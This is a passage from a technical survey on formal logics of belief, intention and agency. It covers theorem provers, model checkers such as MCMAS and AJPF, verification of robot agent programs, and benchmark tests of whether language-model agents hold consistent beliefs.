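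Logics of ability have also been formalised in proof assistants. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) gives a pen-and-paper completeness proof for coalition logic with common knowledge. By one of the logic's axioms, if two groups have no members in common, and one can ensure φ and the other ψ, then together they can ensure both. In 2024, Kai Obendrauf and colleagues formalised a completeness proof for this logic in the proof assistant Lean.

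Most such projects define their own formulas, models and basic lemmas from scratch. In *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, Girlando and Montesi (2026) try to end this duplication with a general framework in CSLib, Lean's computer science library. Its formulas have only five constructors: atoms, falsehood, "not", "or", and a modal operator that can take any number of arguments. To define a particular logic, the user chooses the operators and the conditions on the arrows. The framework yields all 15 of the standard logics that combine the axioms D, T, B, 4 and 5 (B is the axiom for symmetric arrows), including KD45, S4 and S5. CSLib already had a separate version of Hennessy-Milner logic, which describes what a process can do after each action. Deriving it from the framework cut the code specific to that logic by 67%. Girlando and Montesi leave proof systems of the kind formalised in the coalition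 logic project for future work.

*Formalizing a Many-Sorted Hybrid Polyadic Modal Logic in Lean* (Oltean, Macovei and Leustean, 2026) presents a general modal logic to which users can add their own axioms, with a soundness proof checked in Lean. Its applications include security protocols, using an epistemic logic and BAN logic, which describes what the parties to a protocol may believe. The soundness theorem says that whatever the axioms prove is true in every structure where the axioms are valid. If a user's axioms contradict each other, no such structure exists and the theorem guarantees nothing. To rule this out, the user still has to look for a structure where the axioms are valid.

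### The European AI Act

The LogiKEy method organises shallow embeddings into layers. Higher-order logic (HOL) is at the bottom, followed by the logics embedded in it, then a theory of some domain, then a concrete case. A modeller can replace the logic of obligation and keep using the same provers.

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, applies it to the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Lawniczak first identified the operators the law needs, which cover belief as well as obligations, permissions and exceptions. For instance, Article 20 requires providers to take corrective action if they "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the rules, whether or not it does. Lawniczak has tested obligation and agency so far, but not belief.

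The experiments with obligation went well. Part of Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Given an example system with all the listed features, Sledgehammer proved that the law prohibits it. When one piece of information was removed, Nitpick found a counterexample. The duty to correct a system that breaks the rules has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle, and a logic of conditional obligation handled it. One rendering may still be too strong, because it forbids a provider whose system complies from taking corrective action, when the law may only mean that the provider need not take it.

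Agency was harder. Lawniczak embedded a stit logic with time and obligation. Sledgehammer proved most of the axioms and none was refuted, but Nitpick found no model, so the embedding's consistency is unconfirmed. Lawniczak explains that the logic presumably has only infinite models. Two simpler attempts added agents to the logic of conditional obligation. Nitpick found models with up to two worlds for one and only one world for the other. A one-world model is enough to show that axioms are consistent, but in it no agent can be mistaken and no choice can make a difference.

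### Provers for a single logic

Isabelle may find neither a proof nor a countermodel. For some logics, a purpose-built prover always returns one or the other. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes such a prover for stit logic with Horty's account of obligation.

The algorithm assumes that the formula is false at some world and works out what else must be true. For example, if "a sees to it that the door opens" is false, there must be a world in the same cell of a's choices where the door stays shut, so the algorithm adds that world. If every continuation ends in a contradiction, the record of the steps is a proof. If a continuation has nothing left to add and contains no contradiction, its worlds form a countermodel.

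New worlds can require further worlds, so a search with no check for repetition may never end. Only parts of the original formula can appear in the search, so the worlds eventually repeat, and the algorithm stops when it detects a repeat. Lyon and van Berkel argue that an earlier procedure for stit without obligations can run forever because it has no such check.

Lyon and van Berkel use the algorithm to answer three questions about an agent with a list of facts and duties: whether it has a particular duty, whether a choice it is considering complies with its duties, and whether it can still fulfil all its duties. Suppose b ought to press the door's button and also ought to stay at its charger, which is out of reach of the button. The algorithm can prove that b cannot do both, and the proof shows which facts are responsible. The language covers single agents but not groups, so it avoids the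 undecidability of group stit. Even so, they accept that such methods may be too slow for decisions in real time.

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's group does not use possible worlds. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) defines a cognitive calculus as a logic with operators for attitudes such as belief, desire and intention, and rules of inference for them. The meaning of an operator generally comes from these rules. An agent believes only what the rules let it derive, so logical omniscience is not built in.

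Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler's *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) explains how ShadowProver, the prover for their deontic cognitive event calculus, works on a small fragment of the calculus. The same calculus underlies the automated doctrine of double effect. Each belief, obligation and goal has a time attached, because judging an action depends on what the agent believed and intended when it acted. Under one rule, an agent that believes φ, and believes that it has an obligation to do ψ if φ, has ψ as a goal.

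If "believes" is treated as an ordinary predicate, a first-order prover can derive a contradiction from a possible situation. Suppose that b believes crate 17 is in bay 1 and does not believe that the customer's parcel is there. Crate 17 is the customer's parcel, but b does not know this. The prover may substitute one name for the other and conclude that b both does and does not believe the parcel is in bay 1. ShadowProver prevents this by temporarily replacing each belief with a meaningless letter, its "shadow", before calling the first-order prover. If the first-order prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for belief and obligation to derive new formulas and tries again, until it finds a proof or can derive nothing new.

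Govindarajulu and colleagues leave proving the algorithm sound and complete to future work, so a failed search is only weak evidence that a conclusion doesn't follow from the specification. A failed search also produces no countermodel to inspect. The fragment's rule for belief carries old beliefs forward in time. If b believes at noon that the crate is in bay 1 and sees at one o'clock that the bay is empty, the rule combines the two, and b believes a contradiction. A modeller who wants b to change its mind has to add a way of withdrawing beliefs.

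## Checking an agent program against its specification

A proof that b will fetch the crate applies to a real robot only if the robot's program satisfies the assumptions of the proof. To check this, the modeller must be able to interpret the proof's formulas in terms of the program. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of some concrete computational model. For the formula B_b p, this requires a rule that determines whether b believes p in any given state of the running program. Rao and Georgeff's logic, which uses sets of trees, has no such rule.

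The rule can refer to what b has stored, so that b believes p if p is in its database. It can also compare states of the whole system. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, Wooldridge based belief logics on the histories a system produces as it runs.

### Interpreted systems

Interpreted systems, which Fagin and colleagues popularised, ground knowledge by comparing states. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, define one by giving each agent four things:

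- a finite set of local states, which are the possible contents of its memory
- a finite set of actions
- a protocol, which lists the actions available in each local state
- an evolution function, which determines its next local state from its current one and the actions that all agents take at once

The environment, such as a radio channel, counts as one more agent. A global state consists of one local state for each agent. A run is a sequence of global states in which each step results from a joint action.

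Agent b knows φ at a global state if φ is true at every reachable global state where b's local state is the same. Since this is S5 knowledge, b can't know anything false. The modeller can express b's mistake about the crate by defining an atom that is true whenever b's stored map shows the crate in bay 1, wherever the crate actually is.

### Questions for a model checker

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for interpreted systems. Its input language, ISPL, follows the definition above. Lomuscio and colleagues introduce it with the bit transmission protocol, which two robots could use. Robot a has seen whether the crate is in bay 1 or bay 2 and radios this to b over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. Robot a repeats its message until it receives an acknowledgement. Robot b does nothing until the message arrives, and then keeps sending acknowledgements. In ISPL, a looks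 roughly like this:

```
Agent a
  Vars:
    bay : {bay1, bay2};
    ack : boolean;
  end Vars
  Actions = {send1, send2, wait};
  Protocol:
    bay=bay1 and ack=false : {send1};
    bay=bay2 and ack=false : {send2};
    ack=true : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    ack=true if ack=false and b.Action=sendack and
      (Environment.Action=both_ways or Environment.Action=b_to_a);
  end Evolution
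end Agent
```

Robot a has four local states. Robot b has three, depending on whether it has heard nothing, "bay 1" or "bay 2". Only six of the 12 combinations can occur. The proposition p means that the crate is in bay 1, and r means that a has received an acknowledgement. AG means "in every reachable state", and F means "eventually".

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AG((r ∧ p) → K_a K_b p) | once a has the acknowledgement, it knows that b knows p | true |
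| AG((r ∧ p) → p is common knowledge) | a and b also know that they know it, and so on | false |
| p → ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F K_b p | a and b can make sure that b learns p | false |
| p → ⟨⟨a,b,channel⟩⟩F K_b p | they can do so if the channel cooperates | true |

When a formula is false, MCMAS can return a counterexample. For a claim that an agent knows φ, the counterexample is a state where φ is false and which the agent can't distinguish from the current one. For the claim of common knowledge in this example, the counterexample takes three such steps. Robot b can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, so b considers it possible that a is still waiting. If a were still waiting, a would consider it possible that b had heard nothing. If b had heard nothing, b would consider it possible that the crate was in bay 2.

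The third formula is false because the channel could lose every message. The modeller can add a fairness condition instead of assuming that the channel cooperates. This condition makes MCMAS ignore runs where the channel stops working in both directions forever. On every remaining run where p is true, b eventually knows p.

By default, MCMAS doesn't require uniform strategies when it checks ability formulas, so a robot that doesn't know the code to the three-digit lock counts as able to open it. If the modeller chooses the setting that requires them and makes each of the 1,000 codes an initial state, the robot correctly counts as unable to open the lock.

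### State explosion

A model with n yes-or-no variables can have 2^n states, so adding one robot with ten bits of memory can multiply the number of states by 1,024. This growth is called state explosion. MCMAS handles it by storing sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order, with repeated parts merged. For example, if one of a model's 100 variables records whether the crate is in bay 1, the crate may be there in up to 2^99 states, but the diagram for that whole set needs only one question.

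MCMAS also computes with whole sets of states. To find the states where b knows φ, it takes the states where φ is false, adds every reachable state in which b has the same local state as in one of these, and returns the remaining reachable states.

This delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. In one of Lomuscio and colleagues' tests, a warden calls prisoners one at a time, at random, into a room with a light that they can switch on or off. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room. MCMAS checked that they have a strategy for getting released, with these times under its default settings:

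| Prisoners | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 88 | 13 seconds |
| 15 | 123 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 161 | 28 minutes |
| 25 | 196 | 2 hours 25 minutes |

The number of variables is a poor predictor of how long checking takes. A puzzle about what 120 children can work out from each other's answers has 615 variables but took 17 minutes. The order of the questions can affect the time more. A horse-racing puzzle with 40 horses took under four minutes with one ordering and had not finished after 24 hours with another. With the faster ordering, the 35-horse version took 41 minutes, longer than the 40-horse version, because the larger model has a more regular structure.

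Outside puzzles, MCMAS has confirmed known bugs in security protocols and checked a software procurement process with about a million reachable states. But checking a protocol for five robots and then for ten doesn't prove it works for 50. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions of MCMAS for this problem, including MCMAS-P for systems with an unbounded number of agents.

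### Programs made of beliefs and plans

An ISPL file is a model of a program, so checking the file can miss a bug that is only in the program. Some tools check the code of BDI programs directly.

A BDI program stores beliefs as facts and has a library of plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. An intention is a stack of steps still to do, with the next step on top. In each cycle, the program reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, chooses a plan that fits the latest event, puts the plan's steps on a stack and carries out the top one. If a step is a goal, the program puts the steps of a plan for that goal on top of it.

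GWENDOLEN is a BDI language whose designers built it for verification. A delivery plan for b might be:

```
+!delivered [achieve] : {B crate_in_bay1} <-
    fetch_crate,
    drop_at_dock;
```

The first line means that b can use this plan when it acquires the goal of having delivered the crate and believes the crate is in bay 1. The word "achieve" means that b keeps the goal until it believes it has delivered the crate. If b finishes the steps without coming to believe this, it chooses a plan again.

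In these programs, the operators have a definite meaning. Robot b believes that the crate is in bay 1 if its belief store contains that statement. It intends to deliver the crate if delivering it is one of its goals and it has chosen a plan for doing so.

### Following every run

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks GWENDOLEN programs by running them. The GWENDOLEN interpreter is written in Java, and AJPF executes it on a modified Java virtual machine. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, AJPF saves the state, tries one possibility, and later returns to the others. It abandons a branch when it reaches a state it has already explored. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that AJPF checks the agent's actual code before the robot uses it, so the check doesn't slow the robot down.

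AJPF can't search the real warehouse, so the modeller replaces it with a verification environment, which is code that supplies possible sensor readings. Suppose that whenever b drops something at the dock, a scanner there either reports the crate or reports nothing. If it reports the crate, b comes to believe that it has delivered it. Let d mean "b has delivered the crate". The property to check is

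G((B_b p ∧ Intend_b d) → F B_b d),

which means that whenever b believes the crate is in bay 1 and intends to deliver it, b eventually believes that it has delivered it. Leaving out the details of the virtual machine's memory, there are four states:

| State | b's stack, top first | Does b believe d? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal d | no | 2 |
| 2 | fetch crate, drop at dock, goal d | no | 3 |
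| 3 | drop at dock, goal d | no | 4 if the scanner reports the crate, otherwise 1 |
| 4 | empty | yes | none |

The property is false because a run can cycle through states 1, 2 and 3 forever. AJPF returns this loop as a counterexample, and it exposes a bug. Nothing deletes b's belief that the crate is in bay 1, so after a missed scan b goes back to fetch a crate that is already at the dock.

The programmer could make b scan again instead, but the scanner might still never report the crate. The property then needs an assumption such as "if b keeps scanning a crate at the dock, the scanner eventually reports it". Alternatively, the programmer could end the original plan with the step "+delivered", which adds the belief directly. If b completes each step, the property is then true in every run, whatever the scanner reports and wherever the crate is.

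### Robots for nuclear sites

Much of the recent work with these tools concerns robots for nuclear sites, where people can't safely go and regulators require strong evidence. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a GWENDOLEN agent to a four-wheeled inspection robot. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot, and the agent overrides it when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent's only plan is to send a stop signal and add the belief "stopped" when it believes that it is too close to something.

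With AJPF, Benjumea and colleagues verified that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped. This is weaker than the original requirement, which was to stop immediately, because AJPF can't express deadlines. The plan also adds the belief "stopped" itself, so the property can hold whether or not the wheels stop. The code they print for the verification environment supplies "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". If nothing else in the check supplies it, the agent never believes it is too close, and the property is vacuously true.

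Benjumea and colleagues separately checked the link from the signal to the wheels. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to model the component that passes on driving commands. Dafny proved that the modelled component sends a speed of zero whenever a stop request is active, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The component on the robot is a Python program, so this proof is again about a model. In the laboratory they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They add that stopping isn't always safe, since the robot might stop next to a hazard.

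Luckcuck and colleagues have proposed, but not yet built, a similar agent for a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. They suggest that AJPF could check whether the agent will eventually believe that it has reached its destination. The agent's explicit beliefs could also help it explain its actions to an operator, for example by reporting that it changed its route because it believed there was an obstacle ahead.

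### Proving a program correct

Instead of exploring every run, one can prove a program correct from a description of its actions. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues designed the GOAL language and a logic for such proofs in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. A goal in GOAL is a sentence describing the state the agent wants to reach, whereas earlier agent languages such as AgentSpeak and 3APL represented goals as sequences of actions.

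A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base. It believes whatever follows from its belief base, so the program must contain a full classical reasoner. Belief obeys K and D, and since the language has no nested beliefs, axioms 4 and 5 would add nothing. The agent has φ as a goal if φ follows from a single entry in the goal base and the agent doesn't already believe φ. Because each entry counts separately, the agent can have being at home and being at the cinema as goals without having the impossible goal of being at both at once. This definition of a goal also avoids the side-effect problem, because a flat battery doesn't follow from the goal of delivery alone.

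The program consists of actions with conditions on beliefs and goals. The modeller describes each action's effects in Hoare's notation, such as {B holding ∧ B in-room} go-dropzone {B in-dropzone}. To prove that situation φ leads to situation ψ, it is enough to show that whenever φ is true and ψ is not, every action either keeps φ true or makes ψ true, and one particular action is certain to make ψ true. The logic assumes that every action is selected again and again, so the action that is certain to make ψ true will eventually be selected. Longer proofs chain such steps together.

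In 2021, Jensen, in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, began to formalise this logic in the proof assistant. A year later, Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, completed the framework and used it on an agent that has to fetch a block. The agent starts in a drop zone, and the proof has five steps:

| Action | What the agent believes afterwards |
|---|---|
| go to the room | it is in a room with a block |
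| go to the block | it is next to the block |
| pick up | it is holding the block |
| go to the drop zone | it is in the drop zone, holding the block |
| put down | it has collected the block |

Together, the steps prove that the starting situation leads to the agent believing it has collected the block. Jensen also had to prove that the descriptions of the actions don't contradict each other. The framework takes about 2,400 lines of Isabelle and the example another 1,100, which is a lot for an agent with only one useful action in each state. Jensen acknowledges that writing such proofs by hand can be tedious and that Isabelle's automation isn't yet suited to them.

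The framework covers only single agents, and its language has no "every" or "some". It also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state, so the agent can't notice that somebody else has taken the block.

### When the beliefs are wrong

The main limit of checking an agent program is that it verifies only the agent's decisions given its beliefs. Jensen's proof ends with the agent believing that it has collected the block, and the AJPF property ends with b believing that it has delivered the crate. If a faulty scanner reports a crate that isn't there, every verified property can hold even though the crate hasn't been delivered.

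One response is to add the crate's real position to the model of the environment and check that whenever b believes it has delivered the crate, the crate is at the dock. If the model allows false scanner reports, this check fails and the counterexample shows how. If the model leaves them out, the property may hold, but only on the assumption that the scanner is accurate.

A runtime monitor can test such assumptions while the robot works. For example, it could compare b's record of each delivery with the reading from a scale under the dock. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) presents software that checks a finite sequence of states and actions against rules. The check always terminates, but it doesn't show whether other runs follow the rules. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an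 inspection robot whose rules would suit a monitor. The robot must visit four points in a fixed order, keep out of radiation hot spots, and end its mission if its battery runs low.

Monitors rely on sensors too. In Safe-ROS, the safety agent and the navigation software share one laser scanner, so a single fault could make both miss an obstacle. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should ideally have separate computers and additional sensors.

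Designers can also check perception separately. The rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) has a vision component that detects obstacles, another component that chooses where to go and a third that plans routes. Its designers formalised 28 requirements for the whole system. In the proof about the planner, designers can then assume that the vision component reports every obstacle, and they can make this a requirement for whoever builds that component.

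If that component is a neural network, its builders will usually have to test it and estimate how often it fails. Even a low error rate can matter. If b's scanner wrongly confirms one delivery in 1,000, and b makes 200 deliveries a day, a crate will go missing about every five days. Requiring a second scanner with the same error rate to agree would reduce this to about once in 14 years if the two scanners' errors were independent, but dirt on the crate's label could mislead both.

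## Testing whether a learned agent fits the model

A GWENDOLEN robot believes whatever is in its belief store, so a modeller can look up whether it believes p. Suppose a language model controls robot b instead. The model receives orders and camera reports as text and writes b's next action. Its output depends on billions of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for "the crate is in bay 1". The modeller therefore has to decide what B_b p refers to before testing whether b's beliefs obey KD45.

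### Where to look for b's beliefs

Suppose robot b saw the crate in bay 1 and recorded this in a notes file, which the software adds to the model's input at every step. Robot a then moved the crate to bay 2. A worker tells b, wrongly, that the crate is in bay 3. Robot b answers "Yes, bay 3" and drives to bay 1. Its answer suggests that it believes the crate is in bay 3, but its notes suggest that it believes the crate is in bay 1. A researcher could also look for the belief in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

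Statements are the easiest evidence to collect, and a tester can collect them even from a closed model. But a language model may say something to agree with a user or to play a character. Here, b's statement about bay 3 did not predict where it drove.

Activations are harder to interpret. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the beliefs that models attribute to characters in a text. They gave open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what colour Anna believes the cup is or what colour it really is. They then copied a small part of the activations from a run on one text into a run on another. If the answer changes, that part helps to control it.

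They found two such parts. One, the "value slot", holds a colour, and changing it affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. The other, the "router", acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model outputs the colour Anna believes or the real one. Copying the router's activations from a text about another object switched the answer between these two colours every time and never produced the other text's colour.

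A probe, a simple classifier trained on one model's activations at the colour word, identified perfectly whether the colour was Anna's belief or the reality. But the value slot, the part of those activations that controls the answer, works the same way for both. A probe can therefore find information in a place where the model isn't using it to choose its answer.

These experiments concern Anna's beliefs, not the model's own, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs. They mention Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief. The criteria are, roughly, accuracy (the state tracks the truth), coherence (it fits with related states), uniformity (it works the same way across topics) and use (it affects what the model does).

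An agent's memory is the closest match to the belief bases of earlier sections. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) maps BDI beliefs to a language-model agent's stored world state and memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and queued tool calls. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) writes out an agent's beliefs explicitly to study how they change under persuasion.

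A modeller can read and edit a notes file, but the file may not affect what the language model does. The model also has a great deal of information that isn't in the file, such as that crates don't pass through walls. One test is to change "bay 1" to "bay 4" in the notes and see where b drives. If b still goes to bay 1, the notes are not guiding it.

### The case against ascribing beliefs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models do not form beliefs. On their account, a model produces text by repeatedly sampling the next piece from learned probabilities, and nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones. They compare human and machine judgment at seven stages, from perception to values, and find a gap at each. For instance, a person hears the tone of a spoken threat,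 while a model reading a transcript gets only the words. In their view, a larger model has better probabilities but works the same way, and adding memory or tools makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing".

Part of this dispute is about the word "belief". If belief requires human experience, neither b nor a GWENDOLEN robot has beliefs, though modellers can still prove useful things about the robot's belief store. The sampling argument doesn't establish the factual claim that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood, because the computation that produces the probabilities could depend on whether a statement is true. Steele and colleagues cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found a direction in activations that separates true statements from false ones and tested it by intervening on the model. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's warning that probes relying on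 coherence alone can be fragile.

As with a robot's stored map, it is enough to specify what B_b p refers to and then check whether the logic predicts what b does.

### Turning the axioms into tests

Each rule for belief predicts something about b:

| Rule | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (D) | ask about p and about ¬p in separate conversations | b affirms both |
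| Closure (K) | give b invented facts p and p → q, then a task that depends on q | b accepts both facts but acts as if q were false |
| Positive introspection (4) | find a p that b acts on, then ask whether b believes it | b denies believing p |
| Negative introspection (5) | find a p that b has no view on, then ask whether b believes it | b claims to believe p |
| Stability under rewording | state p in two equivalent ways | b affirms one and not the other |

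The conversations must be separate because otherwise the model can make its second answer match its first. The facts must be invented because a model may already know q from training rather than infer it.

If b fails K or stability under rewording, no pattern of arrows fits, and the modeller needs something like a belief base. K holds however the arrows are drawn, and so does stability under rewording, since equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds. Failing D, 4 or 5 rules out only some patterns of arrows. A failure can also mean that the tester measured belief badly. If b drives to bay 1 but denies believing that the crate is there, axiom 4 may be wrong for b, or b may be driving there out of habit.

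*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests consistency in simulations where language models play agents with opinions. It compares a model's answers about whether a claim is true and whether it is false, which should add up to one. When the models could see the evidence, 215 of 288 answer pairs from a Qwen model and 210 of 288 from a Llama model were exactly consistent. For every model, switching between "true" and "false" caused larger discrepancies than paraphrasing the question. A test that only paraphrased the question would therefore have missed much of the inconsistency.

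The probabilities b gives to p and ¬p can fail to sum to 1 without violating axiom D. Suppose that b counts as believing whatever it gives a probability above 1/2. If it gives 0.4 to both p and ¬p, its probabilities are faulty, but it believes neither sentence. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.6, it believes both, which violates D. Averaging these sums over many questions can hide both errors, because sums below 1 cancel out sums above 1.

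A second language model may misjudge whether b's statements are consistent, especially if they refer to each other in a circle. For example, two notes that each say "the other note is true" are circular, but both can be true. In *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), the four models tested called circular but consistent sets of sentences inconsistent 37 percentage points more often than matched sets without a circle. A solver doesn't make this mistake if the sentences are translated correctly.

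Introspection is harder to test, because it requires a measure of belief other than b's own report. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines a related ability, judging Moore sentences such as "the crate is in bay 1, but I don't believe it". One of its measures is how often a model answers that a sentence makes no sense in contexts where the model also answers that a speaker would say it. In one set of results for Moore sentences, with reasoning switched off, this happened in 73% of such contexts for Gemma 31B and 20% for Haiku 5.5. So a model can give conflicting answers about the same sentence, depending on which question the tester asks.

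*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes testing stability by checking whether a model gives the same answer in different contexts, and compares this with paraphrasing the question and with asking the model how confident it is. For robot b, a tester could ask where the crate is during a delivery, during a stock check, and after a worker has made a false claim about the crate. If the answer changes only after the worker's claim, b may have revised its belief rather than been inconsistent. The tester can check this by seeing whether b then drives somewhere else.

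### KaBLE and how the question is phrased

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests how models handle belief, with 13,000 questions based on 500 true statements and 500 false ones. In one task, the user writes "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes. Across 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average accuracy was 92.1% when p was true and 54.4% when it was false. When the believer was a third person, such as James or Mary, accuracy on false statements was 80.7%.

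The models that answered no seemed to apply axiom T, which rules out false beliefs, to what the user believes. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that language models have trouble recognising and affirming personal beliefs, a problem that would matter in medicine or counselling.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with 10 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, replacing "I believe" with 18 different expressions. The gap is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, in percentage points:

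| Expression | Gap |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | +50 |
| I am certain | +49 |
| I believe | +28 |
| I seriously doubt | −14 |

Nguyen and Salim attribute the gap to "task confusion", in which the models check whether the claim is true instead of answering whether the user believes it. A model that does this will tend to deny that the user believes a falsehood, and also that the user doubts a truth. This would account for the gap reversing for doubt, which would be hard to explain if the models lacked the concept of a false belief.

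The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample of answers, about 43% explicitly checked the claim. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions and found that a single sentence forbidding fact-checking removed much of the weakness that KaBLE had seemed to reveal. For four expressions of positive belief ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no extra instruction, 37.2% when the instructions required fact-checking, and 80.7% when they forbade it.

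The right answer in this task is always yes, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. The instruction may therefore have improved the models' understanding of the question, or it may only have made them more likely to answer yes. Adding questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?", would help distinguish these explanations. Nguyen and Salim leave this to future work.

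Another experiment did control for agreement. It reduced the attention that models pay to the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at saying whether the claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. The study included no closed frontier models, so the size of the gap in the best current systems is unknown.

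### Beliefs about beliefs

Robot b also needs beliefs about what a believes. Benchmarks usually measure this ability by counting how often "thinks" appears in a question, but You, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that this count is misleading. They find the latest event that settles each layer of a question, and define the question's "effective order" as the number of different events they find.

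In the crate story, the question "Where does a think b thinks the crate is?" has an effective order of two because a different event settles each layer of belief. The move settles where a thinks the crate is, and b's earlier sighting settles where a thinks b thinks it is. The question "Where does b think a thinks the crate is?" also has two layers, but both are settled by the robots seeing the crate in bay 1 at the start. A model can therefore answer it correctly while ignoring the difference between b's view and a's.

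Most questions in existing benchmarks are of this easier kind. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, need four different events. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

You and colleagues built a benchmark, HopToM, in which every layer of the 1,000 main questions depends on a different event. They tested it on recent models, which answered without extended reasoning:

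| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

With reasoning switched on, the four models averaged about 60% on fourth-order questions about the stories written as prose. People in a small pilot, who could not reread the stories, got about 9% right at fourth and fifth order. At least half of two open-weight models' wrong answers to fourth-order questions would have been correct for a shorter chain of believers.

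In a Kripke model, the arrows determine beliefs about beliefs to every depth. This assumes an agent can follow any level of nesting, which is unrealistic for learned agents. A belief base with a limited number of nested sentences fits them better, and the test results suggest where to set the limit.

Models also have trouble recalling what someone believed before changing their mind. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, generated conversations in which a speaker changes their mind at a planned point. In one, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were good at identifying what the speaker believed after the change, but much worse at recalling what the speaker believed before it. An agent with this weakness can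 correctly identify what b believes now but be unable to say what b believed when it set out, which the agent needs to know to judge whether b was to blame for a wasted trip.

### Testing intention by what an agent does

An agent that intends to do something should also act on that intention. In the planning study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best success rate fell from 78% for written plans to 40% for acting step by step. The study covered 1,800 episodes, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each attempted 50 tasks with six prompting strategies and three agent designs. These older models lack the training for long reasoning that newer ones have. Reasoning roughly tripled accuracy on fourth-order belief questions, so it may well help with these tasks too.

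When agents acted step by step, about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action that was impossible in the current state. They could query the state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, didn't help. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state.

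Ten of the tasks had no solution. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. The systems recognised this in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks ended with a claim that no plan existed, so the systems weren't just reluctant to give up in borderline cases.

A rational agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is impossible, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues say that these systems almost never did so. But this rule applies only to an agent that has noticed that the goal is impossible, so the results don't show that the systems break it. The impossibility followed from the task description, and the systems may have failed to infer it, which would be a failure of closure rather than commitment. To test commitment, one could tell b outright that bay 2 is permanently sealed, confirm that it accepts this, and see whether it still tries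 to deliver the crate there. If it does, its goals don't persist in the way Cohen and Levesque describe.

### From reinforcement learning to stit

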